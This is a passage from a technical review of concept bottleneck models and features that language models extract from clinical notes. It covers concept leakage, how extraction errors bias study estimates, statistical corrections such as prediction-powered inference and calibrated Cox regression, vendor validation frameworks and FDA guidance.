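Here C is the true value, Ĉ the predicted value and Y the outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept can also carry extra information about a different concept. For example, an "enlarged heart" column does this if it tracks heart failure.

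Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in models that graded arthritis on knee X-rays from one concept at a time. With joint training, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 when the input was the concept's true value. A predicted concept could outperform its true value by this much only if it contained other information about the knee.

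Joint training encourages this because the model scores better when the concept contains information about the outcome. Margeloiu and colleagues report that sequential training gave results similar to the true values, but in their table the sequential models did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the tenth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain how a concept can leak information even without joint training. They trained a model to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, using images that contained neither. The right answer was always "no", so the concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second model, given only the two predicted probabilities, told odd from even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities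 varied with the shape of the digit, and the second model used this variation. CHiLL's continuous values could leak information in the same way, as in the earlier example where a note on heart failure raises the value for "enlarged heart".

Training creates a stronger incentive to encode extra information in the concepts when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. With the true values of those two, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third condition. The model also assigned the wrong importance to the concepts. Switching to yes/no values does not fully prevent this problem, because the team found that a large enough set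 of yes/no concepts can still carry more information than their names suggest.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies four main causes of leakage: concept values that can carry too much information, an incomplete list of concepts, a final model of the wrong form, and too little training on labelled concepts. All four can affect a zero-shot pipeline that uses continuous values, a few queries and a simple regression.

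### An "enlarged heart" column that measures illness

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart, 200 are severely ill, and the two are unrelated. Regardless of heart size, 30% of the severely ill patients die, compared with 5% of the others. When asked whether the heart is enlarged, a language model answers "yes" for every patient with an enlarged heart, but also for half of the severely ill patients whose hearts are normal.

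| Patients | Number | Deaths | Enlarged heart | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart and severely ill | 40 | 12 | yes | yes |
| Enlarged heart only | 160 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Severely ill only | 80 | 24 | no | yes |
| Severely ill only | 80 | 24 | no | no |
| Neither | 640 | 32 | no | no |

With the true values, 10% of patients die whether or not they have an enlarged heart, so the feature has a weight of zero and an AUROC of 0.50. With the language model's answers, 44 of 280 patients with a "yes" die (15.7%), compared with 56 of 720 with a "no" (7.8%). The AUROC rises to 0.59 and the weight to 0.8, so the odds of death appear to be 2.2 times as high for patients with an enlarged heart. The prediction improves because of errors in the answers, and the higher risk implied by the weight does not exist. A chart review would give this feature an F1 of 0.83, which many teams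 would accept.

The query "Is the patient at risk of death?" is the extreme case. It helps the prediction only by capturing general illness, and the record contains no true answer to compare with the model's, so nobody can calculate how much it leaks. When McInerney and colleagues had the language model predict death directly, it did slightly better than their regressions on named features. A team that judged queries only by predictive performance would therefore keep this query and could drop the rest.

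### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage as often necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be less accurate. In a test with 22 concepts for classifying birds, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed inputs identified 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts almost as well as the first.

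The two models also gave their largest weights to nearly the same concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs were the same, compared with 4.45 for two versions of the model without leakage trained from different random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why one should then call the leaky model less interpretable. The result also shows that somebody auditing the features would not have found the leakage by looking at the largest weights.

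*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. Extra information about the outcome can be useful if it is well controlled, but extra information about other concepts is always undesirable. By this rule, an "enlarged heart" column that tracks heart failure would be unacceptable, no matter how much it improved the prediction.

The bird model had separate inputs for the extra information, but CHiLL's regression has only named columns, so anything extra must enter through one of them. A team can add a column for general illness, such as a severity score calculated from laboratory values. In the example of 1,000 patients, an accurate column for severe illness would reduce the weight of "enlarged heart" to zero, because within each level of severity, patients with a "yes" die as often as patients with a "no". A drop in weight does not prove that the feature was leaking,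 because a faithful feature would also lose weight if enlarged hearts really did make patients sicker.

Leakage scores can help when true values are available, but a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two scores for four kinds of bottleneck model, one for extra information about the outcome and one for extra information about other concepts. One design scored almost zero on both only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts.

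### Correcting a feature to see what happens

Named features let a clinician correct a wrong value and get a new prediction. If the regression uses the column as its name suggests, the new prediction should usually be better. In the example of 1,000 patients, it is worse for the 80 severely ill patients with a wrong "yes". Their true risk of death is 30%. The model predicts 15.7% with the wrong answer and 7.8% after the clinician corrects it to "no".

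Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues study this effect in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which replies to Espinosa Zarlenga. He had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. First, the extra inputs should contain everything relevant that the concepts lack. Second, information about each concept should stay in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. In their experiments, incomplete lists of concepts were associated with more harm.

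Verghese and colleagues also distinguish between correcting every concept and correcting a few, which is all a busy clinician is likely to do. Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended training models to predict well once all concepts are correct. They found that this reduced the harm from a full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from a partial one. Adding a penalty for every correction that worsens the prediction substantially reduced that harm.

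A team that has already done a chart review can run this test with little extra work by replacing the extracted values in the regression with the reviewed ones. If the predictions get worse, the regression was probably relying on something other than the concept. The test must include patients whose original predictions were right, because only those predictions can become wrong.

### A model for acute respiratory distress syndrome

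*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used extracted concepts to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, among 1,953 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. The basic model, which used laboratory values and other structured data, had an accuracy of 0.69. Adding Llama 3's answers to eight yes/no questions, drawn from discharge summaries, radiology reports and heart ultrasound reports, raised accuracy to 0.79.

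The team compared three of the eight concepts with expert labels. The last column shows the ARDS model's accuracy when it used only that extracted concept alongside the structured data.

| Concept | Patients who had it | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy for ARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.8% | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Cardiac failure | 34.4% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Pancreatitis | 2.7% | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

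Pneumonia was the most useful of the eight concepts for predicting ARDS. But going by these figures, Llama answered "yes" for about 69% of patients, including half of those who did not have pneumonia. A single "yes" from any chunk of a patient's text was enough to mark the patient as positive, and Llama was asked whether the text "suggests" pneumonia, so a passing suspicion could count. The column may partly record doctors' worry about the patient's lungs rather than pneumonia itself, and that worry would be a good clue to ARDS.

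Another of the eight concepts was the overall impression that the patient had ARDS, which restates the outcome. Narain and colleagues argue that text-based concepts are less prone to leakage because clinicians wrote the notes independently of the labelling. However, an expert assigned the ARDS labels by reading the patients' notes, radiology reports and heart ultrasounds, so the labels and the concepts drew on much of the same text.

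The evidence that leakage fell is also weak. The team's main measure is the mutual information between predicted and true diagnoses, which rises whenever predictions improve, whether or not leakage is the reason. They also calculated leakage scores but reported them only for the 14 structured concepts. Across those 14, the average extra information about other concepts fell from 0.015 to 0.010, but the average extra information about the outcome rose from 0.012 to 0.020.

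Narain and colleagues show that changing concepts can correct wrong diagnoses. In one patient, Llama had reported a cardiac arrest that never happened, and removing it restored the correct diagnosis. A clinician could have made that change from the record. In another patient, the team corrected the diagnosis by changing the "ARDS" concept to "no", which requires already knowing the answer. The team made such changes only for patients whom the model had misdiagnosed, where a changed diagnosis is always an improvement. In the model without extracted concepts, replacing values with the median corrected 64 of 123 errors when the team left related concepts unchanged, the same number as replacing them with the true values. When the team also adjusted related concepts, the true values corrected 80 errors and the median corrected 73.

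### Letting the outcome choose the queries

In CHiLL, an expert writes the queries. In the Bayesian method of Feng and colleagues, a language model proposes them and the data decide which to keep. The method starts with a small set of queries and repeatedly removes one. It shows the language model which phrases in half of the notes best predict the outcome, asks for replacements, and has the model answer each proposed query for every note. In the simplest version, it accepts a new query with probability

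min(1, L_new / L_old),

where L is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the outcomes in the other half of the data. A query that predicts better always replaces the old one, and a worse one sometimes does.

The team proves that, with enough data, the method settles on the set of queries whose extracted answers best predict the outcome, even if the language model's proposals are poor. If the answers to a query about enlarged hearts also reflect how ill the patient is overall, the method will favour that query because of this.

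In a simulation, Feng and colleagues generated outcomes from five facts in MIMIC-IV social histories, such as smoking and unemployment, and checked whether the method would rediscover them. With 400 notes, the method predicted outcomes as well as a model that was given the five true concepts. The team counted a discovered query as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 with the answers to a true query, and confirmed by hand that the matched queries were closely related. This is a reasonable test of whether the method finds the right subject, but it is too loose to test faithfulness. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, heart failure and an enlarged heart have a correlation of 0.78, so a query about one would meet the threshold for matching the other.

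The method also added four queries to a hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure, and the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians gave the new features an average of 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, compared with at most 2.1 for features from the other methods. They were judging whether a feature such as "history of drug use" ought to predict readmission, not whether the language model had correctly identified the patients with that history.

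### Predicting haemorrhage before labour

Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025) guarded better against leakage in *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models* by using only information recorded at least three days before admission for delivery. They trained their models on 15,399 deliveries and tested them on 4,593 later ones from the same hospital network.

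| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Structured data and extracted features | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Notes, with a language model trained to predict haemorrhage directly | 0.79 to 0.80 |

The notes contain useful information that the structured data lack, and the named features capture much of it. The result held for two definitions of haemorrhage, one based on blood loss recorded in the notes and one on treatments such as transfusion, so errors in reading the blood loss are unlikely to explain it. Woo and colleagues also reviewed all the extracted features in 100 charts, but the article gives no accuracy for individual features. Their extractor was a small Llama model trained to imitate a larger one, so its accuracy may differ from that of zero-shot extraction.

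Even with the early cut-off, the notes include clinicians' own forecasts. One extracted feature was "high-risk postpartum hemorrhage", found in 191 of the training deliveries. A reader can verify that a note contains this assessment, but the feature's weight shows only that doctors can anticipate some haemorrhages, and not what they noticed. Woo and colleagues raise a related concern about the direct model, that a clinician worried about a patient may write the notes in a way that helps the patient get treatment.

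Some of the weights are surprising. Known risk factors such as a previous haemorrhage raised the odds, as expected, but bleeding during the current pregnancy lowered them, with an odds ratio of 0.88. The team suggests that doctors may have monitored these women more closely, or that the feature included harmless spotting. Closer monitoring is compatible with a faithful feature, while the inclusion of spotting would mean that the query was too broad. Misread denials of bleeding could also have lowered the odds ratio, and the regression does not show which explanation is correct.

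The features from the notes include both pre-existing diabetes, with an odds ratio of 1.17, and type 2 diabetes, with an odds ratio of 0.84. Most women with type 2 diabetes should have a "yes" for both, and for them the two odds ratios nearly cancel out (1.17 × 0.84 = 0.98). A clinician who looked only at the second ratio would conclude that type 2 diabetes protects against haemorrhage.

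## Effects of extraction error on study results, and how to correct them

Researchers also use extracted features to estimate how common a condition is or how much it raises the risk of a complication. Extraction errors carry over into these estimates. How much they distort the results depends on how many patients the model gets wrong and which ones.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

In the earlier table of 1,000 notes, the model found 90 of 100 patients with a condition and wrongly flagged 45 others. Suppose the condition is a clotting disorder, and a researcher wants to know how much it raises the risk of bleeding after surgery. Suppose also that 20% of patients with the disorder actually bleed, compared with 10% of the others.

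If the model's errors have nothing to do with bleeding, the 135 patients with a "yes" are a mixture of 90 who bleed at the higher rate and 45 who bleed at the lower one. Their combined rate is 16.7%. The rate among the 865 patients with a "no" is 10.1%. The researcher therefore sees a difference of 6.6 percentage points instead of 10. In general,

observed difference = true difference × (PPV + NPV − 1),

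where NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of "no" answers that are right. Here the factor is 0.667 + 0.988 − 1 = 0.655. For a condition that only 1% of patients have, the same sensitivity and specificity give a factor of 0.15, and a true difference of 10 points would appear as 1.5.

If the model extracts the outcome instead of the risk factor, the difference between groups is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.85 in this example. For ratios, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) points out in *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance for drug studies that use health records, that missed cases may not bias a risk ratio if there are almost no false positives. Suppose a complication affects 2% of one group and 1% of another. A model that misses half the cases but produces no false positives finds 1% and 0.5%, so the ratio is still 2. A model with a sensitivity of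 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 finds 6.7% and 5.9%, a ratio of only 1.15.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

Clinicians write a discharge summary at the end of a stay, when they already know whether the patient bled. After a bleed, they may discuss a possible clotting disorder that tests later rule out, and a model may record it as present. Bleeding can also lengthen the summary and push the final list of diagnoses past the model's text limit, so the model misses real disorders. Both errors are differential because they depend on the outcome.

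The next table keeps the model's totals at 90 true positives, 45 false positives and 10 missed cases, and changes only which patients are misclassified. In the third row, 27 of the 45 false positives are patients who bled, and none of the missed cases are. In the fourth row, all 10 missed cases are patients who bled, but only 2 of the false positives are.

| Source of the feature | Bled, "yes" group | Bled, "no" group | Difference in points |
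|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Model, errors unrelated to bleeding | 16.7% | 10.1% | 6.6 |
| Model, extra false positives after bleeding | 34.8% | 7.3% | 27.5 |
| Model, extra missed cases after bleeding | 8.9% | 11.3% | −2.4 |

The estimate nearly triples in one case and changes sign in the other. Yet all three versions of the model have a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.77. A team reviewing charts can detect the problem only if it calculates these scores separately for patients with and without the outcome. Using only notes written before the outcome, as Woo and colleagues did for haemorrhage, removes this source of error but discards whatever clinicians recorded later.

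Two features extracted from the same note can also share errors. Suppose two conditions are absent in all 1,000 patients, but the model wrongly reports each one in 5% of the 500 short notes and 18.5% of the 500 long ones, as it might if it kept the highest value across chunks. Among patients flagged for the first condition, 15.6% are also flagged for the second, compared with 11.2% of the rest, an association produced by note length alone. The FDA similarly warns that two kinds of misclassification that would each weaken an association can exaggerate it when they are linked.

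### Prediction-powered inference

A team that has reviewed a random sample of charts can use that sample to correct an estimate for the whole dataset. The most widely discussed method is prediction-powered inference, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. Its simplest use is estimating a prevalence.

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 13.5% of 10,000 notes. Reviewers read another 400 notes, chosen at random, for which the team also has the model's answers. In these 400, the model has 18 false positives and 4 missed cases, so it overcounts by 14 patients, or 3.5 points. The corrected prevalence is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10.0%. As a formula,

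estimate = mean model answer in the unreviewed notes + mean of (reviewed value − model answer) in the reviewed notes.

Suppose the reviewers found the condition in 46 of the 400 notes, or 11.5%. The model's answer was "yes" for 60 of these notes, or 15.0%, compared with 13.5% of the other notes. The sample therefore probably has too high a share of patients with the condition, and the correction method adjusts for that.

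The confidence interval combines two sources of chance. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

σ_f² / N + σ_e² / n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's answers, N the number of unreviewed notes, σ_e² the variance of the errors and n the number of reviewed notes. In the example this is 0.117/10,000 + 0.054/400, which gives a 95% interval from 7.6% to 12.4%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 reviewed notes. The reviewers' count alone would give a wider interval, from 8.4% to 14.6%.

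This basic version can also do worse than using the reviewed charts alone. According to a variance formula in the guide by Song and colleagues, the basic version helps with a yes/no feature only if PPV + NPV − 1 is above about 0.5, assuming the team reviews a small share of the notes. Alsentzer and colleagues' uterine rupture feature, with a PPV of 0.36, would not meet this condition.

A refined version called PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the model's answers a weight λ:

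estimate = 11.5% + λ × (13.5% − 15.0%).

A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate of 10.0%, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight in this example is about 0.63, which gives 10.6% with an interval of about 2 percentage points either side. Chen and colleagues use the squared correlation between the model's answers and the reviewed values to calculate how much reviewing this saves. The squared correlation here is 0.56, so reviewing 400 charts and using the model's answers gives about the same precision as reviewing 860 charts without the model.

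The method does not require an accurate model, but the reviewed notes must be a random sample or be suitably weighted using known selection probabilities. If reviewers skip the charts that are hardest to read, the correction will reflect only the easier ones. The method also requires reviewed notes that were not used to train the model or tune the prompt. Song and colleagues show with housing data that reusing training data makes confidence intervals too narrow.

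### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions in which the extracted feature is the outcome. As Wang and Li describe it, the researcher replaces each patient's outcome with

g + (S / π) × (Y − g),

where g is a prediction of the reviewed value Y, S is 1 if somebody reviewed the note and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selecting that note for review. Suppose the prediction is 1, reviewers correct it to 0, and the note had a 25% chance of selection. The new outcome is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.25 = −3. This is an impossible value for one patient, but it also accounts for the three similar notes that nobody read. Because π can differ between notes, a team can review more of the doubtful ones.

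In prediction-powered inference, g is the language model's answer itself. Design-based supervised learning instead fits a second model to the reviewed notes to predict the reviewed value from the language model's answer and the other variables in the regression. In Wang and Li's test on hate speech, with 300 human labels, the typical error of the coefficients was 5.2 percentage points using human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning reduced this to between 4.8 and 4.9 when it used the language models' most likely category. Direct correction increased it to between 5.7 and 6.3.

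Correction can also make estimates less accurate. In their data on protests, regressions had errors of 3.4 to 4.0 points without correction and 4.3 to 4.4 points after design-based correction. The original bias was evidently small, and the correction added chance error because it relied on a sample of only 450 labels. But a researcher cannot know that the bias is small without reviewed labels.

### Correcting a Cox regression from a vendor's summary

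Hospitals and researchers often buy extracted data from a company that does not share the reviewed charts. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) shows how a buyer could correct an analysis without those charts. The method applies to Cox regression, the usual model for the time until an event such as death. The model's coefficients are logarithms of hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in two groups.

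The vendor takes its reviewed sample and regresses the true value of each variable on the extracted values of all of them. The resulting coefficients form a calibration matrix B, with one row for each true variable and one column for each extracted variable. The researcher runs an ordinary Cox regression on the extracted data and then calculates

corrected coefficients = (Bᵀ)⁻¹ × uncorrected coefficients,

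where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns and ⁻¹ means taking the inverse.

With a single yes/no feature, B is PPV + NPV − 1. For the model in the table of 1,000 notes, the researcher would divide the coefficient by 0.655. An uncorrected coefficient of 0.30 (hazard ratio 1.35) would become 0.46 (hazard ratio 1.58).

In a regression with several features, an error in one can distort the coefficient of another. Sondhi illustrates this with MIMIC-IV patients by adding artificial errors to their SOFA scores and their records of diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). With these errors, the uncorrected coefficient for COPD is approximately 0.55 times its true coefficient plus 0.40 times that of SOFA, with a small contribution from diabetes. COPD would appear to raise the risk of death even if it had no effect, because its coefficient would include part of the effect of severity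 that the noisy SOFA score does not capture.

This is why two extraction pipelines with the same precision and recall can bias a study differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure and 200 have an enlarged heart, and the two are unrelated. Heart failure raises the risk of death from 10% to 40%, and an enlarged heart has no effect. Both pipelines find 90% of the heart failure cases, whatever the heart's size, and have 45 false positives. Pipeline A spreads its false positives evenly, while all of pipeline B's are patients with an enlarged heart. A linear regression of death on extracted heart failure and true heart size gives these effects, in percentage points:

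| | Heart failure | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Pipeline A | 19.7 | 0.0 |
| Pipeline B | 21.1 | −4.8 |

With pipeline B, an enlarged heart seems to protect patients. Most patients with both an enlarged heart and a "yes" for heart failure do not have heart failure, so they die less often than the regression predicts. The calibration matrix shows how the false positives are distributed among patients, which precision and recall do not show.

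The method assumes that event times are exact. It also assumes that extraction errors do not depend on the outcome, so it would not correct the results of the bleeding study with differential errors. A further assumption is that extracted and true values are linearly related, which usually holds only approximately for yes/no features. Even when these assumptions hold, a small error remains, which shrinks as extraction improves.

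Sondhi tested the correction on simulated studies of 1,500 patients, with 300 more in the vendor's reviewed sample. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient, so it should be about 95%. The corrected intervals account for uncertainty in the calibration matrix.

| Variable | True coefficient | Bias before | Bias after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
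|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, first | 0.60 | −0.114 | −0.029 | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Continuous, second | −0.40 | −0.008 | 0.020 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Yes/no, first | 0.50 | −0.256 | −0.015 | 3.8% | 94.4% |
| Yes/no, second | −0.35 | 0.121 | 0.012 | 50.0% | 95.2% |

The correction removed most of the bias where the bias was large, but slightly increased it for the second continuous variable. In a second set of simulations, which used nonlinear relationships, coverage for the two yes/no variables was only about 88% even when the nonlinearity was mild. This limit matters because most of the features discussed here are yes/no variables. The errors in both sets of simulations came from formulas, not from a language model.

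### Survival studies with few reviewed charts

If researchers have the reviewed charts themselves, they can drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the outcome. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (Xie, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation, MAPS, which allows errors in both the outcome and the risk factors.

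In its simplest form, MAPS fits the same survival regression three times. The first uses reviewed values in the reviewed patients, the second uses error-prone values in those same patients, and the third uses error-prone values in everyone else. The final estimate is

first − W × (second − third),

where W is a weight calculated from the data. If the error-prone values show a stronger association in the reviewed patients than in the rest, the reviewed sample probably overstates the association, and MAPS lowers the estimate. W approaches zero when the error-prone values are uninformative. The method can also use patients for whom reviewers checked only the outcome or only the risk factor.

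Xie and colleagues tested MAPS on 1,026 cancer patients in Chicago who received immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that make the immune system attack tumours. They asked whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to have immune-related side effects. Reviewers had checked every chart, so the team could hide some of the reviewed values and see how well MAPS reproduced the result from the full set. The error-prone values came from diagnosis codes, but extracted features could be used instead.

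Autoimmune disease appeared to raise the risk when the analysis used codes alone, with a hazard ratio of 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09), but the hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29) with the reviewed values. Ordinary shrinkage towards 1 cannot explain this change of direction. It may have occurred because patients who frequently see doctors collect more codes of every kind, which would link errors in the risk factor to errors in the outcome.

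The codes for autoimmune disease matched the reviewers' answers for 92.2% of patients but captured only 26.3% of the cases. Answering "no" for everyone would have matched at least as often.

On average, MAPS gave estimates close to those from the full review. When about 15% of patients had complete reviewed data, its confidence interval for autoimmune disease was 6.0% narrower than the interval from the reviewed charts alone. For one class of drugs, which the team did not have to extract, it was 23.1% narrower. Poor codes therefore added little information about the main question. A 15% sample would include only about 12 patients with an autoimmune disease, too few for any weighting to make up for.

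### The VALID framework

Companies that sell extracted data have their own ways of showing that it is reliable. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in a medical journal in 2026, proposes a framework called VALID. The framework comes from Flatiron Health, which supplies cancer data and so has a commercial interest in the result.

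VALID has three parts. The first compares each extracted variable with the values recorded by expert human abstractors, and can do this separately for different patient groups. The second automatically checks for implausible or contradictory values. The third runs the same analysis on the extracted data and on human-abstracted data, or compares the result with an outside standard.

Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, a conference abstract also from Flatiron, applied it to 373,524 patients with prostate cancer:

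| Part of VALID | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of variables | F1 for initial diagnosis and its date | 2.10% lower than for human abstractors |
| | F1 for metastatic diagnosis and its date | 2.11% lower |
| | F1 for whether the cancer resisted hormone treatment | 0.52% lower |
| Plausibility check | Share with more than one line of treatment while metastatic cancer still responded to hormones | 3.3% higher than in abstracted data |
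| Replication | Median survival with one class of drugs | 25.3 months, against 24.4 in abstracted data |
| | Median survival with another class | 15.8 months, against 15.9 |

Two people abstracted each chart in the test sets of 349 to 500 patients, so the human abstractors can be scored too. The survival figures also agree well, but medians can be similar even when there are extraction errors. If a tenth of the patients in a group did not belong there but lived about as long as the rest, the median would hardly change.

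Sondhi calls VALID the most complete specification of its kind but argues that it does not show how reliable a new estimate will be. F1 does not determine the bias in a regression, as the two pipelines above illustrate. Even when two survival curves match, a coefficient adjusted for several other extracted variables may be wrong. A replication covers only the analysis the vendor ran, and a customer will usually run a different one.

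VALID does, however, check for problems that Sondhi's correction assumes are absent. Flatiron Health explains that a date error of only a few days can put events in the wrong order, even when scores for individual variables are high. Sondhi's method assumes that event times are correct, and it does not cover studies that select patients by an extracted diagnosis, as many cancer studies do. The results of a replication reflect all these errors together, including any that nobody thought to model. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*, an earlier test, ran several common types of cancer analysis on machine-extracted variables and reached conclusions similar to those from expert abstraction.

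Vendors could estimate and publish a calibration matrix. They already have the paired data it requires, and publishing the matrix would reveal no individual records. Sondhi also asks them to report how precisely they estimated the matrix and how much variation it leaves unexplained.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's nonbinding guidance of July 2024 applies when a company uses health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug. It recommends that companies define each important variable both as a medical concept and as a procedure for finding it in the data. If AI extracts the variable, the guidance says the study protocol should describe the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it and the results of its validation. The guidance does not endorse any particular AI technology.

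The FDA guidance recommends testing the procedure on a sufficiently large and representative sample of the study's own patients. Checking the variable for every patient is the most rigorous option, but the FDA accepts that this may be impossible. How much checking a study needs depends on how certain the answer must be and how much errors could change it. Where possible, reviewers who confirm outcomes should not know which treatment a patient received. A company may also need to measure accuracy separately for each treatment group.

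The FDA also recommends quantitative bias analysis, which estimates how misclassification could have changed the result. The bleeding study with extra false positives shows how this works. Of the 110 patients who bled, the model flagged 47. If a chart review finds that the model catches every real disorder in this group but also flags 30% of patients without one, the true number x satisfies

x + 0.30 × (110 − x) = 47,

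so x = 20. The same calculation for the patients who did not bleed gives 80 with the disorder. The bleeding rates are then 20% and 10%, and the apparent difference of 27.5 points returns to 10. In practice, the team would repeat the calculation over a range of plausible error rates.

In January 2025 the agency issued a more general draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). *AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) reports that the draft proposes judging an AI system's credibility by its particular use and the risk involved. *DIA* (Eglovitch, 2026), an account of a June 2026 conference, describes the document as still a draft and quotes an official who said companies wanted practical examples. Another official warned that AI models "are not good at finding rare events".

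### Correcting towards the right concept

All these corrections move an estimate towards what the reference measures. In the earlier example, diagnosis codes found half of the 100 cases and added 9 false ones. If a team used those codes as the reference, prediction-powered inference would estimate a prevalence of about 5.9% instead of the true 10%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 5.9% without moving the estimate closer to 10%.

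Chart review has the same limit when the notes are wrong or the rules for reading them do not match the question. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues would need angiography in a suitable sample to correct an estimate of how many patients have narrowed coronary arteries, and not just how many CT reports describe them. But doctors usually reserve that test for patients they suspect of having the disease.

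The FDA advises caution when the reference standard itself has important limitations. For a question such as "Is the patient at risk of death?", reviewers can give only their own forecasts, so a correction would replace the model's forecasts with theirs.
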